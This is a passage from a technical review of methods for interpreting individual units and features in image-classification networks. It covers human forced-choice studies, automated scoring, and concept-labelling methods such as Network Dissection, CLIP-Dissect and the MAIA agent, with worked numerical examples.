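A synthesised image for one unit in AlexNet looks like a lighthouse, but the resemblance doesn't show how the unit responds to other lighthouses or to things that aren't lighthouses. The image alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the unit detects lighthouses.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several ways of deciding whether a unit is selective for a kind of object. For human judgement, they used a learned generator to make 100 images for each unit and showed them to people together in a panel. They calculated the other measures from the responses of thousands of units to the roughly 720,000 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly.

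Precision, a common measure, considers only the photographs that excite a unit most. If 50 of the top 60 show lamps, the unit's precision for lamps is 83%. Earlier researchers counted any unit above 75% as an object detector. But the collection averages about 720 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, so those 50 would be only about 7% of the lamp photographs. The unit may respond to the rest no more strongly than to chairs.

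Gale and colleagues therefore also measured how often a unit responds to photographs of the object (its hit rate) and to photographs of other things (its false-alarm rate). Even the most selective units missed many photographs of their supposed object, responded to many photographs of other things, or both. Gale and colleagues conclude that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that precision gives a misleadingly high estimate of selectivity.

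This conclusion depends on a strict definition of an object detector, which must separate one whole category from all others. A unit that responds to fur would fail as a "dog" detector because cats can also excite it, but its preference could still be consistent and easy to describe. The results are evidence against naming a unit after the object someone sees in its preferred images, but they don't rule out other names.

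### Less extreme photographs and larger networks

By 2023, researchers were asking whether the first forced-choice results had made synthesised images look more useful than they are. In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) tried to establish an upper limit on what people can learn from synthesised images. According to their abstract, participants had to match five sets of natural images instead of choosing between two photographs. As the title states, they concluded that synthesised images don't sufficiently explain hidden units.

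In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original forced-choice task again on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of those answers passed all their quality checks. About 30 people judged each unit.

The study tested whether larger or more modern networks are easier to understand. Larger networks might be easier because they have more units, so they might not need to represent several features with the same one. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million. Two had learned from 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million labelled photographs.

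With natural reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Natural images were more helpful than synthesised ones wherever the team compared the two, even for a network trained to resist adversarial examples. That network's synthesised images were more useful than those of its ordinary version, as one might expect if it responds less to speckle, but they were still far less useful than natural images.

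The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The new photographs, previously the most and least activating in the whole collection, now came from slightly less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but the change reduced performance with synthesised images almost to chance. Performance with natural images also dropped sharply, and fell further when the photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. Some units that people had found easy became hard, while others remained fairly easy.

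People predicted responses to the extreme photographs quite well but often failed with photographs only slightly less extreme. This finding is an experimental counterpart to the worst-case proof by Geirhos and colleagues.

The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds most strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars, because its reference images would show cats while the new photographs might show cars. The team checked the distribution of activations for signs of this and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly rather than separate peaks. This makes such units less likely but doesn't rule them out, because activations for cats and cars can overlap and form one smooth hump. Even if some units were polysemantic in this way, the participants' mistakes would still show that the reference images had left out part of what those units respond to.

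### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing people is expensive. Covering every unit in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares images. For each trial, the program does the following:

1. It uses DreamSim, the model trained to match people's judgements of similarity, to compare each new photograph with every reference image.
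2. For each new photograph, it averages the similarities to the strongly activating references, averages the similarities to the weakly activating ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is D₊ for the photograph that really does excite the unit more, and D₋ for the other.
3. It converts the difference between the two results into a probability of choosing correctly: p = σ(α(D₊ − D₋)).

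Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns 0 into 0.5 and large positive numbers into values close to 1, and α sets how quickly it rises. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

The paper gives α as 0.16. Multiplying by 0.16 would limit p to about 0.65, because the similarities lie between −1 and 1, yet the paper reports average scores of up to 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 gives more sensible results. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones. Then D₊ is 0.3, D₋ is −0.1, and p = σ(0.4/0.16), or about 0.92.

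The program's scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.80 across units and 0.98 across networks. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, so chance variation would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 across units. The team also tested the program's predictions on units that nobody had judged. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units the program had scored as easiest and worst on those it had scored as hardest, with randomly chosen units in between.

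This allowed the team to score more than 70 million units from 835 networks. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified photographs better tended to have less interpretable units, and units also tended to become less interpretable as a network trained.

The program matches photographs to photographs by how similar they look, without ever producing a description of a unit. This is enough to reproduce most of the differences between the units people find easy and the ones they find hard. People can presumably do the task the same way, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could put the feature into words.

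### Choosing by elimination

Another weakness of the forced choice is that the program can score high because the wrong photograph resembles the weak references, even if the correct one has no particular resemblance to the images that excite the unit. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to both the strong and the weak references, while the other photograph has similarities of 0.2 to the strong references and 0.5 to the weak ones. Then D₊ is 0 and D₋ is −0.3, which gives p = σ(0.3/0.16), or about 0.87.

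People can do the same. If the weak references show corn and so does one of the new photographs, a participant can choose the other photograph without any idea of what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, published in May 2026, investigated this. It repeated trials from the 2023 study but replaced the most-activating natural images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. People can learn almost nothing from these photographs about what activates the unit, so anyone relying on them should do no better than chance.

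Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% of the time for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (46 people, 1,840 trials). Both rates are significantly above 50%. The weakly activating images presumably provided the extra information, since participants in Borowski and colleagues' study who saw no reference images performed close to chance.

Knowing what a unit doesn't respond to tells people something about it, and the suppression experiments show that this information can matter. But it doesn't tell them what the unit does respond to, which is what researchers usually want the task to measure.

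Elimination also makes it hard to compare networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which makes ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts each network's baseline from its score. ResNet-50 is then 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 or 27, so ViT-B/32 looks slightly more interpretable.

Another reasonable correction, besides subtracting the baseline, is to divide people's gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible. For ResNet-50, people gained 23 of the 40 points between the baseline and a perfect score, or about 57%. For ViT-B/32, they gained about 26 of about 46 points, which is also about 57%. By this measure the two networks are equally interpretable. The raw scores are still a poor basis for ranking networks, but the control experiment doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is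 more interpretable than ResNet-50.

Borowski and colleagues found that when participants saw no weakly activating images, one natural image helped them more than one synthesised image. Elimination can't explain that difference, though it may have contributed to the larger percentages in the study's main experiment. The occlusion experiment also used only strongly activating references, and it measured separately how well people did without any. The comparisons between networks are less secure. The baselines for two networks differed by more than six percentage points, while the average scores of all 835 networks differed by no more than eleven. Part of that ranking may therefore reflect how often elimination works, and the program can't separate out that effect.

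### Pointing to a feature and describing it

The same team replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The features came from sparse autoencoders, not from single neurons. The team trained one autoencoder on the last layer of each of six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text.

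To compare similar features across the networks, the researchers chose one photograph for each of 559 broad categories. For each network, they picked the three features that contributed most to classifying each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network, because some features were picked for more than one photograph.

For each feature, participants saw a synthesised image made with MACO, the nine natural images that activated the feature most, and nine heatmaps showing where in those images it was active. The team recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

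The team scored each click using a heatmap of the feature's activation across the new photograph. They ranked the activation at the clicked point against the rest of the photograph, then rescaled the rank so that a point with average activation scores 50 and the most active point scores 100.

Descriptions don't have a correct answer in the same way, so the team used two indirect measures. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a person's description and small crops from the nine natural images, each centred on the point where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with images of unrelated features scored about 0.19, and the highest scores were about 0.35. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a model that compares sentences. Each feature in this task received about three descriptions.

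The table shows the typical score for each network. Pointing, plausibility and agreement are medians.

| Network | Learned from | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
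| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the conventional network of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. People didn't find CLIP's features easier to put into words, even though CLIP had learned from text. The advantage of conventional training is less clear for the smaller ViT-S, whose pointing score was almost the same as those of DINOv3 and CLIP. When the team scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different attribution method, ViT-B still ranked first, but ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

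### What these scores measure

The pointing scores are high, but they are hard to interpret without knowing how people would score if they had never seen the feature. The paper treats 50 as chance, but random clicks average 50 only if half of the picture has below-average activation. When a feature is active in one small area, most of the picture is below average, and if that share is 80%, random clicks average about 35.

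The team selected features that helped the network classify photographs, and many of these probably lie on the main object. People don't click at random, so someone who ignored the reference images might still do well by clicking on the object. People could use a similar shortcut to beat chance in the occlusion task, by considering which copy hid less of the object. The paper doesn't report a control for clicking on the object, so this could explain some of the success at pointing.

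The measures of description have different problems. Plausibility depends on how CLIP matches words to pictures, a limitation the team acknowledges. It is also measured only on images that already excite the feature, so "bird" may fit nine photographs of beaks quite well even if the feature doesn't respond to birds with hidden beaks. The crops help somewhat. For one feature, CLIP scored "stingray's bulging eyes" higher than "stingray" against crops, but not against whole photographs. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because three people can all write "dog" for a feature that responds to fur.

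People may also be able to locate an individual feature but not name it well, or the reverse, and the paper shows examples of both. A person may recognise an odd pattern of ridges wherever it appears without having a word for it. Or they may find "crowded street" an obvious name for a set of photographs but have no idea where to click.

Across the six networks, however, those with higher pointing scores also tended to have higher plausibility (a correlation of 0.84) and agreement (0.82). The team suggests that either task alone may be enough in future work. That may be reasonable for ranking networks, although six is a small number. It wouldn't be safe for studying a particular feature, because success at pointing doesn't show that someone's description is right.

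Participants always saw the synthesised image, the natural images and the heatmaps together, so the study also can't show which of the three helped. The heatmaps may explain much of the success in the pointing task, since they show directly which parts of nine photographs matter. The results therefore don't overturn the earlier finding that natural images are more helpful than synthesised ones, and they don't show how well people understand single neurons. The features also depend partly on the autoencoder. When the team trained a second autoencoder for each network from a different random start, only about half of the features for CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the features without a match changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points.

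### Which features people find easier

The strongest predictor of a network's scores was how concentrated its features were. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on pointing (correlation 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, because people can see what to look at when the region is small, but have to guess what matters when a feature is active across half the picture. The way the team marked random clicks can't explain the result, because it lowers the scores of concentrated features.

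The 2023 study tested the same idea on individual units and found no reliable relationship. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the 2023 study compared units using forced choice, while the other result compares averages over the sparse features of six networks. Those networks also differ in many other ways. To show that concentration itself makes features easier to understand, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the rest of the network the same.

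The evidence on whether better networks are harder to interpret is also mixed. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports no significant relationship between a network's interpretability scores and its performance, and concludes that the two are largely independent. But it compared only six networks, so only a very strong relationship could have reached significance. The correlations for classifying photographs and for dividing them into regions were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. The automated comparison of 835 networks found that better classifiers had less interpretable units, though elimination can affect the score it used. These studies give no reason to expect networks to become easier to interpret as they improve, but don't establish whether they become harder to interpret.

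### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their descriptions. It correlated with plausibility at 0.34 and with agreement at 0.30. The mismatch was clearest for DINOv2. Participants were more confident about its features than about those of any other network, but it had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Some of the disagreement may only be in the wording, since the sentence model can give low similarity scores to different descriptions of the same thing. But the low pointing scores suggest that many participants had misunderstood the features.

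One likely reason is that preferred images don't show when an interpretation is wrong. Nine photographs of birds on branches immediately suggest "bird", and if the feature actually responds to branches, nothing in the photographs reveals the mistake. Participants in the early forced-choice experiments learned after each trial whether they had chosen correctly, but a researcher who names a neuron from its images usually gets no such feedback.

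Clarity ratings for sets of images have a similar weakness. When Zhou and colleagues compared MACO with a diffusion model, the four people also described the common theme of each set. Two language models did the same task and, like the people, rated the diffusion model's images higher. But neither the people nor the models had to predict how the feature would respond to anything. Realistic pictures of one kind of object would get a high rating even if the generator had supplied the object and the feature responded only to its edge.

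## Matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts

Someone who names a neuron from its preferred images has no list of possible names to choose from and no score for how well a name fits. Researchers can instead start with a list of concepts, record the neuron's responses to thousands of photographs and calculate which concept fits those responses best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this approach, because visualisations produce "images which themselves must be interpreted".

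Testing a neuron's label on many photographs lets researchers count how often the neuron responds when the concept is absent and how often it fails to respond when the concept is present. A synthesised picture shows neither kind of failure.

### Overlap with labelled pixels

The photographs in *Network Dissection* come from a collection called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. A program added colour labels, while labels for scenes and textures apply to a whole picture. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each neuron in a convolutional network, the method works as follows:

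1. Run every photograph through the network and record the neuron's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the photographs.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels labelled with each concept, L, using a score called intersection over union: IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|. The top adds up the pixels that are in both M and L, and the bottom adds up those in at least one of them.
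5. Give the neuron the concept with the highest score, and count it as a detector for that concept if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron's mask has 1,000 pixels across all the photographs, the label "dog" covers 800, and 200 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 200 = 1,600 pixels, so the score is 200/1,600 = 0.125. This is three times the cut-off, so the neuron counts as a dog detector. But 80% of its active pixels lie outside the dogs, and it misses three quarters of the dog pixels. With a mask and a concept of these sizes, an overlap of 70 pixels would pass, leaving 93% of the active area outside the dogs.

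A strict cut-off would cause other problems. Activation maps are coarse, so an enlarged map can't follow an object's outline closely. The mask also has a fixed size, however common the concept is. If "sky" covers 20,000 pixels and all 1,000 pixels of a neuron's mask lie within the sky, the score is only 0.05. The neuron responds strongly only to sky, yet scores lower than the "dog" neuron. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank. The score is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for naming a particular neuron.

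To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 image regions that most activated each neuron in a network trained to recognise places, and asked whether a phrase described most of the regions. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already found interpretable. The test also used only the most activating regions, so a label could pass even if it failed for most of the mask.

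The team also used the method to compare neurons with random directions in the last convolutional layer. They rotated the layer's axes, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons but preserves all the information in the layer. The layer then matched 80% fewer different concepts. This supports the anecdotal report in *Feature Visualization* that random directions are interpretable less often than neurons.

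### Logical combinations

A single concept can't describe a neuron that responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the score but allowed logical formulas as labels, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The method now looks for

L* = argmax IoU(M, L)

where L can be any formula up to a chosen length. There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the best ten, then combines each of these with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT. It keeps the ten best formulas and repeats the process until it reaches the maximum length.

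For 512 neurons in a network trained to recognise places, the average score rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One neuron's best single concept was "bullring", which scored 0.05. Its longest formula scored 0.17. That formula included pitches, courts and baseball grounds but excluded football fields and railings. Most people would probably summarise it as "sports grounds", which is more accurate than "bullring" but leaves out the exceptions.

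Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

The higher scores are weak evidence that longer formulas explain more. Raising the maximum length can't lower the best possible score, because all the shorter formulas are still allowed. A low score is also easy to improve. Suppose that, in the example above, "sofa" covers 90 pixels outside the dogs, and 15 of them are in the neuron's mask. "Dog OR sofa" then scores 215/1,675, or 0.128, slightly more than "dog" alone, even though five sixths of those sofa pixels are outside the mask. With over a thousand concepts to choose from, the search can keep adding weakly matching ones until the formula fits better but no longer gives a reader a clear idea of the neuron.

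A better search doesn't raise the scores much. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the highest-scoring allowed formula. Beam search had missed that formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But for the ResNet neurons where the two searches disagreed, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. The low scores therefore come mainly from the concepts, the masks and the limit on formula length.

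The same work shows that a formula can imply something about a neuron that no photograph in the collection can test. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The collection has no such photograph, so the formula "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit" gets exactly the same score without that implication.

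### Labels without marked pixels

Marking pixels by hand is slow, and it limits the list of concepts to those people have marked. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses the image-text model CLIP instead, so it can combine any collection of photographs with any list of words. Its word list was usually the 20,000 most common English words.

For each photograph x, CLIP estimates p(t|x), the probability that the word t fits it better than the other words on the list. The method then ranks the photographs by the neuron's average activation and gives each word a score:

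score(t) = Σ log[1 + q(x)(p(t|x) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

Here q(x) is the assumed probability that photograph x is a true example of what the neuron responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating photograph to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others, so they add nothing to the sum. The first part of the score is high when a word fits the top hundred photographs. Because q(x) never exceeds 0.998, a photograph that doesn't fit the word at all lowers the word's score by at most about 6 points, so one odd photograph can't rule a word out. The second part, with λ set to 1, lowers the score of words that fit the top photographs of many neurons in the layer.

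Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. With the 1,000 class names as the list, it chose the correct name for 95% of the output neurons in ResNet-50. On a network trained to recognise places, it was right for 58% of the neurons whose class was in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Output neurons are an easy case, because each was trained to match a concept on the list. The team also judged the labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons and considered 65.5% of them a good match.

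The method can find the correct label even when no photograph shows the concept. Using a collection without any dogs, it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 neurons that stand for dog breeds. It also identified neurons for two kinds of heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because CLIP measures some resemblance between these animals and herons. A label like this would be hard to check for a neuron in a middle layer, because the photographs would not show the concept it names.

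CLIP-Dissect also discards where in the photograph the neuron is active, because it averages each activation map. Oikarinen and Weng call this its main limitation compared with earlier methods.

### How the threshold changes the label

All of these methods divide a neuron's responses into those that count and those that don't, and the choice of cutoff can change which concept matches. The unit f from the earlier example gives 0.9 for a bright spot, 0.1 for a dark disc and 1 for both. A cutoff of 0.5 selects the images with a bright spot, with or without a dark disc, while a cutoff of 0.95 selects only the images with both.

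| Threshold | Images that count as active | Formula that fits them exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Spot and disc together | Spot AND disc |
| 0.5 | Any image with the spot | Spot |
| 0.05 | Any image with the spot or the disc | Spot OR disc |

All three formulas fit perfectly, but they describe the same unit differently. At the highest threshold, units g and h from the same example also get the label "spot AND disc", although only h needs both. A high threshold therefore has the same problem as preferred images.

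The labels of neurons in real networks also depend on the threshold. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that, at a lower threshold, colours became more common and objects less common among the labels of 100 neurons. The paper concludes that neurons recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. It argues that larger masks alone can't explain the change, because they also overlap more with small concepts. But a mask much larger than a concept gets a low score even if it covers the concept completely. Colours cover large areas, so they gain from larger masks whatever the neuron responds to, which probably explains part of the change.

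The paper's solution is to divide each neuron's activations into five ranges and find a formula for each. With three concepts per formula, a neuron's description can contain 15 concepts. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) agree that weaker activations matter but object that such a description is hard to understand.

To measure how much the strongest activations contribute to a network's performance, they had set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in the network's accuracy and error on 50,000 photographs. On average, the hundred photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth for 31%. Each of the top hundred mattered about seven or eight times as much as an average photograph, but a hundred is too few to account for much of the total.

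### Weighted sums of concepts

Linear Explanations avoid a threshold by predicting the activation itself:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + … + wₙP(cₙ|x)

Each P(c|x) is the probability that photograph x contains concept c, and each w is that concept's weight. The probabilities come from either existing labels or the image-text model SigLIP. A program chooses up to ten concepts and sets the weights to make s(x) as close as possible to the neuron's activation on 70% of the photographs. It uses another 10% for adjustments and keeps the remaining 20% for testing.

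One neuron in ResNet-50, for example, has a formula that begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and snow scenes activate it most. Many of the photographs that activate it less strongly show dogs, which the older methods missed. Snow and dogs may be more closely related than they seem, since photographs of sled dogs contain both.

The test score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A second SigLIP model predicts the activations from the description, so that the first model's mistakes don't automatically count as correct. The table shows averages for neurons in the layer before the output.

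| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, trained to recognise places | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Linear Explanations has an advantage in this comparison because it can use up to ten concepts and is designed to fit the full range of activations, while the older methods give one concept, chosen to fit the highest activations. But even a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's responses.

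A weighted sum would completely describe the units f and g. From pictures that show the spot and the disc separately, the program could work out that f gives the spot a weight of 0.9 and g only 0.1, which their synthesised images can't show. This advantage depends on having suitable photographs, because the program can't separate the effect of a bird from that of a branch if the two always appear together.

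A weighted sum also can't represent a neuron that needs two things together. The best weighted sum for h gives the spot and the disc equal weights, which wrongly implies that h responds to either of them alone. If the four possible images are equally common, its predictions still have a correlation of 0.82 with the real activations. A weighted sum can therefore score highly despite a basic mistake about how the neuron combines its inputs.

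### Saliency and selectivity

A neuron can be strongly related to "dog" and equally strongly to "cat", "grass" and many other concepts. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) separately measures how strong a relationship is and how exclusive.

The first measure, saliency, is the normalised mutual information between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept. It is 0 if knowing the activation says nothing about whether the concept is present, and it can be at most 1. The second, selectivity, is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency:

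selectivity = saliency for this concept / sum of saliencies for all concepts on the list

Suppose a neuron's saliency is 0.2 for "dog" and 0.05 for each of four other concepts. Its selectivity for "dog" is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If researchers add 16 more concepts, each with a saliency of 0.05, the selectivity falls to 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, although the neuron hasn't changed. Knauer and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity depends on the length of the list, so values from different lists aren't comparable.

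Mutual information doesn't need a threshold and can detect suppression, which a mask of the highest activations misses. But it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers a neuron's activation. A neuron that becomes active whenever a dog appears can have the same saliency as one that falls silent, so a researcher has to check which is the case before writing that a neuron "responds to dogs".

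Searching thousands of neurons and hundreds of concepts will also turn up some strong relationships by chance. ConceptTracer estimates how strong these would be by shuffling the concept labels among the examples many times and recalculating both measures. Knauer and colleagues tried this on TabPFN, a network for data in tables, using hospital emergency records with medical diagnoses as the concepts. After correcting for the number of comparisons, fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for a particular diagnosis. The calculations would work equally well for labelled photographs, but this result doesn't show how common such neurons are in image networks.

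### When the list has no suitable concept

Every method here returns the best label on its list, even if none is good. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". They concluded that it responds to vertical rails, which nobody had labelled. Someone who read only the formula could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

The opposite problem is a label that is too broad. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a neuron qualifies as a detector for "snowy mountain" because it was active for 95% of new pictures of snowy mountains, above the required 80%. But it was also active for 53% of other pictures. If one picture in a hundred shows a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate this neuron will show one.

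La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, got broad labels for neurons in a network trained to distinguish species of birds. They compared three ways of labelling pixels, one of which used a program that recognises only a fixed set of everyday things. This method often produced labels such as "bird", which covered 67% of the neurons' strongest activations on average, but only about 3% of the labelled area strongly activated the neuron. The label fits the photographs, but it would fit them for almost any neuron in a network shown only birds.

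Another used Broden-style labels that people had made for photographs of everyday scenes, since nobody had marked suitable concepts in the bird photographs. This produced labels such as "pool table", with a score of 0.33, more than eight times Network Dissection's cut-off. La Rosa and Gilpin call such labels hallucinations of the network. The neuron may really respond to pool tables, perhaps because of their colour, but we learn little from this about what it does with birds.

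Their own approach uses a program that can mark any concept a user names, including species and colours. On a scale from 1 to 5, a hundred people rated the resulting labels as much more relevant to the task than those from the fixed set (4.30 compared with 2.59). But they rated the fixed set's labels higher for matching the highlighted parts of the images (3.83 compared with 3.32), possibly because a broad label such as "bird" is hard to fault for any picture of a bird.

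Labels can also depend on whether people or a program marked the pixels. When La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two using the same list of concepts, the labels for the strongest activations had only 56% of their concepts in common. Some differences were small, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others arose because the list had no name for the pattern the photographs shared.

Users can add a missing concept and run the search again. One neuron appeared to respond to shop windows, but its best label was "trade name" until La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, which raised its score. They knew what to add because they had looked at the photographs that activated the neuron and thought of a name themselves.

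## Writing free descriptions of what a neuron prefers

La Rosa and Gilpin manually added names that were missing from a list, and captioning programs and language models can now do the same. But many phrases fit any set of photographs, from "things outdoors" to a full description of the top picture, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Preferring a specific description to a likely one

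Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) proposed such a rule in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. Their method, MILAN, trains a captioning model on people's descriptions of the image regions that most activated particular neurons. Given a new neuron's regions, the model can estimate how likely a person would be to write a particular description of them.

Simply choosing the likeliest description gives poor results, because people often write something vague, such as "animals", which would suit a great many neurons. MILAN therefore takes into account how common a description is in general:

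score(d) = log p(d|E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of image regions, p(d|E) is the probability of description d given those regions, and p(d) is its probability regardless of the neuron. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known. CLIP-Dissect later adapted this idea to a fixed list of words, subtracting a similar term.

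Suppose a neuron's regions show the noses of dogs, mostly spaniels. The table gives invented probabilities for three descriptions, along with their scores, which use natural logarithms.

| Description | p(d\|E) | p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.2 | 0.1 | **−1.61** | −0.46 | 0.69 |
| Dog noses | 0.05 | 0.002 | −3.00 | **0.11** | 3.22 |
| Wet noses of brown spaniels | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −6.91 | −1.15 | **4.61** |

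The description depends on the value of λ. If λ is too low, the description is vague, and if λ is too high, the score favours unusual phrases that fit only some of the pictures. The neuron doesn't determine the right level of detail, so a researcher has to choose it, as with the λ that controls the smoothness of a synthesised image. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) object that MILAN's descriptions are often too narrow to capture broad concepts.

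The score also measures only how well the words fit the regions that excite the neuron most. If those regions all show a nose and some fur, MILAN cannot determine which of the two is needed to excite the neuron.

### An agent that runs experiments

To test a description of what a neuron prefers, someone has to show the network new images. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this work in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Their system, MAIA, is a language model that can also interpret images. It uses tools to retrieve the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing images and measure the neuron's activation for each. It then uses the results to choose what to try next.

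Suppose a neuron's top photographs all show birds on branches. The agent, MAIA, can request images of a bird in flight and of an empty branch, or have the bird removed from one of the photographs. If the empty branch excites the neuron and the flying bird doesn't, MAIA can replace "birds" with "branches" in its description. The team reports that MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, for neurons in trained networks and for artificial test neurons whose correct descriptions were known.

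The experiments depend on the editing tool doing what the agent asks. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried such edits on a network trained to recognise places. Removing a volcano from a photograph reduced the activation of a "volcano" neuron almost to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for a "steam train" neuron. In other cases, the editor left the object in place or changed unrelated parts of the picture. Some edited images had a different resolution from the original, which may have lowered the activation by itself. A drop in activation therefore supports a description only if someone has checked that the edit changed nothing else.

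The description also depends on which experiments the agent runs. An agent that tests the guess "birds on branches" only with more birds on branches will keep getting strong activations, even if the birds have no effect on the neuron.

### Guessing, drawing and scoring

LINE, the method that Zaigrajew and colleagues propose, is a simpler loop with no editing. It needs a neuron's activations but not the network's weights, and works as follows:

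1. Show the network 50 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Put the names of the five classes that activate the neuron most on a scoreboard, along with five random ones.
2. Ask a language model to read the scoreboard and propose a new concept of one to three words.
3. Have an image generator draw five pictures of the concept, varying the camera angle and lighting.
4. Run the pictures through the network and take the neuron's average activation as the concept's score.
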